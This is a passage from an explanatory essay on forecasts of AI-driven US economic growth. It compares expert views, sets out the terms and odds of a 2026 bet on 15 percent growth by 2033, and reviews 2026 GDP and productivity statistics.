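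Imas observes that economists tend to be at the low end of such collections and technologists at the high end. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of 10 to 15 percent a year. However, in the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI company staff and policy researchers gave the same median as the economists, 2.5 percent, and people disagreed far more within each group than the groups did with each other. The split may be between a few prominent people and everyone else, although the survey included only 27 AI company employees, too few to settle what staff at those companies think.

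Anthropic's research has not always matched its chief executive's forecast either. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to the bank BMO. That would roughly double the usual rate of productivity growth and bring GDP growth to around 4 percent. BMO contrasts this with a widely cited Congressional Budget Office study, which assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and make output 1 percent larger by 2036.

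Forecasters also disagree about why their forecasts differ. Cunningham has argued that most of them accept similar economics but have different expectations of what AI will be able to do. If so, the forecasts should converge as AI's abilities become clear. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement in their long-run forecasts and found that most of it concerned how very capable AI would affect the economy. If that is right, the disagreement could persist through years of impressive AI, and only data on growth and adoption would settle it.

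Moll and Imas agree with the technologists about AI's capabilities and accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, yet they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, though they stress the enormous uncertainty and don't call it a forecast. They suggest that people who expect more are extrapolating from their own surroundings, and may also be engaging in wishful thinking or attracted by the mathematics of growth theory.

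These explanations for other people's errors are plausible, but they are not evidence about growth. Economists also have biases, since their training rests on a century in which 2 percent growth was nearly always a good guess. The baseline of 4 to 5 percent is also less cautious than it sounds, since it is about twice the survey's median forecast and close to the growth rate in the final year of the substantial scenario.

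Charles Jones holds a similar view, although he coauthored the paper that contains the extreme scenario. In a summer 2026 article summarised by Conversable Economist, Jones writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he expects its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. But he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth for the next decade or two.

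Some recent forecasts of AI progress have moved closer to the scenario's timetable. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

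Patel's timetable would deliver the AI that the extreme scenario requires, but only just in time for firms to adopt it. Erdil's timetable would make 15 percent growth in 2029 unlikely, though he has argued as much as anyone that explosive growth is possible. Neither was forecasting GDP for 2029.

### The bet

In August 2026 five people bet on whether the US would have a year of at least 15 percent growth in real GDP per head by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 that it would not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which they negotiated on the social network X over three days.

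The bet compares each quarter's GDP per head with the highest level in any quarter at least one year earlier, so rebounds from a slump don't count as growth. In mid-2021, for example, output was about 12 percent above its level of a year before but about 2 percent above its late 2019 peak, and the bet would have counted only the 2 percent. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

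The fast-growth side wins as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the result depends on the third official estimate for that quarter. If no quarter has qualified when the first figures for the end of 2033 come out in early 2034, Moll and Ho win. Payments rise with consumer prices, and the parties trust each other to pay instead of having a third party hold the money.

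Each dollar staked on fast growth wins four, so that side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The document calls this the implied probability, but it only reflects the odds the two sides agreed on. Suppose Moll thinks the chance is 2 percent and MacAskill thinks it is 40 percent. Moll then expects to gain $9,000 from their part of the bet, and MacAskill expects to gain $10,000. Both would accept these odds, though neither thinks the chance is 20 percent. Moll's published view that even growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" suggests that he puts the chance far below 20 percent.

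After a year of 15 percent growth, most people with investments would be much richer, so another $100,000 would matter less to them. If a dollar were worth a quarter less after such growth, someone betting on it would need to put its chance at 25 percent to break even. MacAskill's case may be different, because Moll would pay any winnings to a charity of MacAskill's choice working on AI safety or similar risks, and such a charity might need the money most in a fast-growing world. A knowledge worker who feared unemployment could also bet on fast growth as insurance, without thinking they were likely to win.

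Five people who volunteered on social media are not a market, and Ho alone provides five-sixths of the money on the sceptical side. The bet is useful mainly because it commits both sides to a number, a date and an official statistic, which public arguments about explosive growth rarely do. The Marginal Revolution post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls it a genuine and important disagreement, and its author would side with Moll.

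The extreme scenario would only just win the bet. Its GDP grows by 16.6 percent in the year to January 2030, or a little over 16 percent per head. But the bet uses quarterly averages, and growth is still speeding up then. By interpolation, GDP per head in the last quarter of 2029 would be about 15.5 percent higher than a year earlier, at the edge of the range where the bet isn't settled until a third estimate is published. A measurement error far smaller than the one Epoch AI warns of in official statistics could change the outcome. If growth continued to follow the model's curves through 2030, later quarters would probably settle the bet.

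The sceptics could also win if the scenario is right about everything except speed. If AI's reach, use and savings did not hit the scenario's 2030 values until mid-2033, growth would peak at around 9 percent by the earlier rough calculation. Moll and Ho would then win the bet even though the economy would end up about a third larger than without AI. Conversely, the fast-growth side could win without AI if there were a war economy like that of 1941 to 1943.

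### Growth and productivity in 2026

Real GDP grew at a strong annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the newest figure available, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so GDP rose by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself.

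By the earlier shortcut, growth in the second half of 2026 would be roughly 4 percent a year on the extreme path and 3 percent on the substantial one. Third-quarter growth of 4.3 percent therefore fits the extreme path, but a single quarter is weak evidence. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2 percent two quarters later. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, so the revision was nearly as large as the gap between the two paths.

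Growth on the extreme path would come from AI doing more of the country's work, whereas much of the growth in 2026 has come from building data centres. Brown attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

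That figure looks too high as a measure of AI's net contribution. If a company buys $10 billion of imported chips, the accounts add $10 billion of investment and subtract $10 billion of imports, so GDP stays the same. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software about equalled imports of computers and chips in the third quarter, so their direct effects on growth roughly cancelled out. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly domestic labour and materials. The true contribution is therefore probably above zero but well below 1.3 points.

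Productivity is the better test, because AI that does more of the work should raise output per hour. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in six years. The Bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4 percent, slightly above its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous twelve years.

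Economists credit little of this improvement to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge AI's effect on overall productivity small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, though they expect large and persistent effects later. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics attributes the fast growth to investment in equipment and research, and to workers staying in their jobs long enough to get better at them. Some of that investment is presumably in AI, but Martin does not single it out.

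Company managers' accounts do not contradict the official data. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that they found no sign yet of gains from AI in official productivity figures, a delay that fits the pattern of earlier technologies.

The clearest sign of a possible AI effect is in one small sector, information, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Its output per worker grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) names AI as a possible cause. The growth was about 6 points above the sector's average of 7.7 percent since 2010. Because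 the sector produces roughly a twentieth of GDP, that extra growth adds about 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. Some of it probably comes from companies selling AI and computing, and their growth is weak evidence that other firms are using AI to save work.

Official statistics may be slow to show a change that has already begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds no strong evidence of a lasting shift in two standard productivity measures, but it finds that the data resemble the mixed signals of the early 1990s, which came before a surge in productivity. That surge led to GDP growth of 4.7 percent in 1999, so even a repeat would leave growth far below 15 percent.
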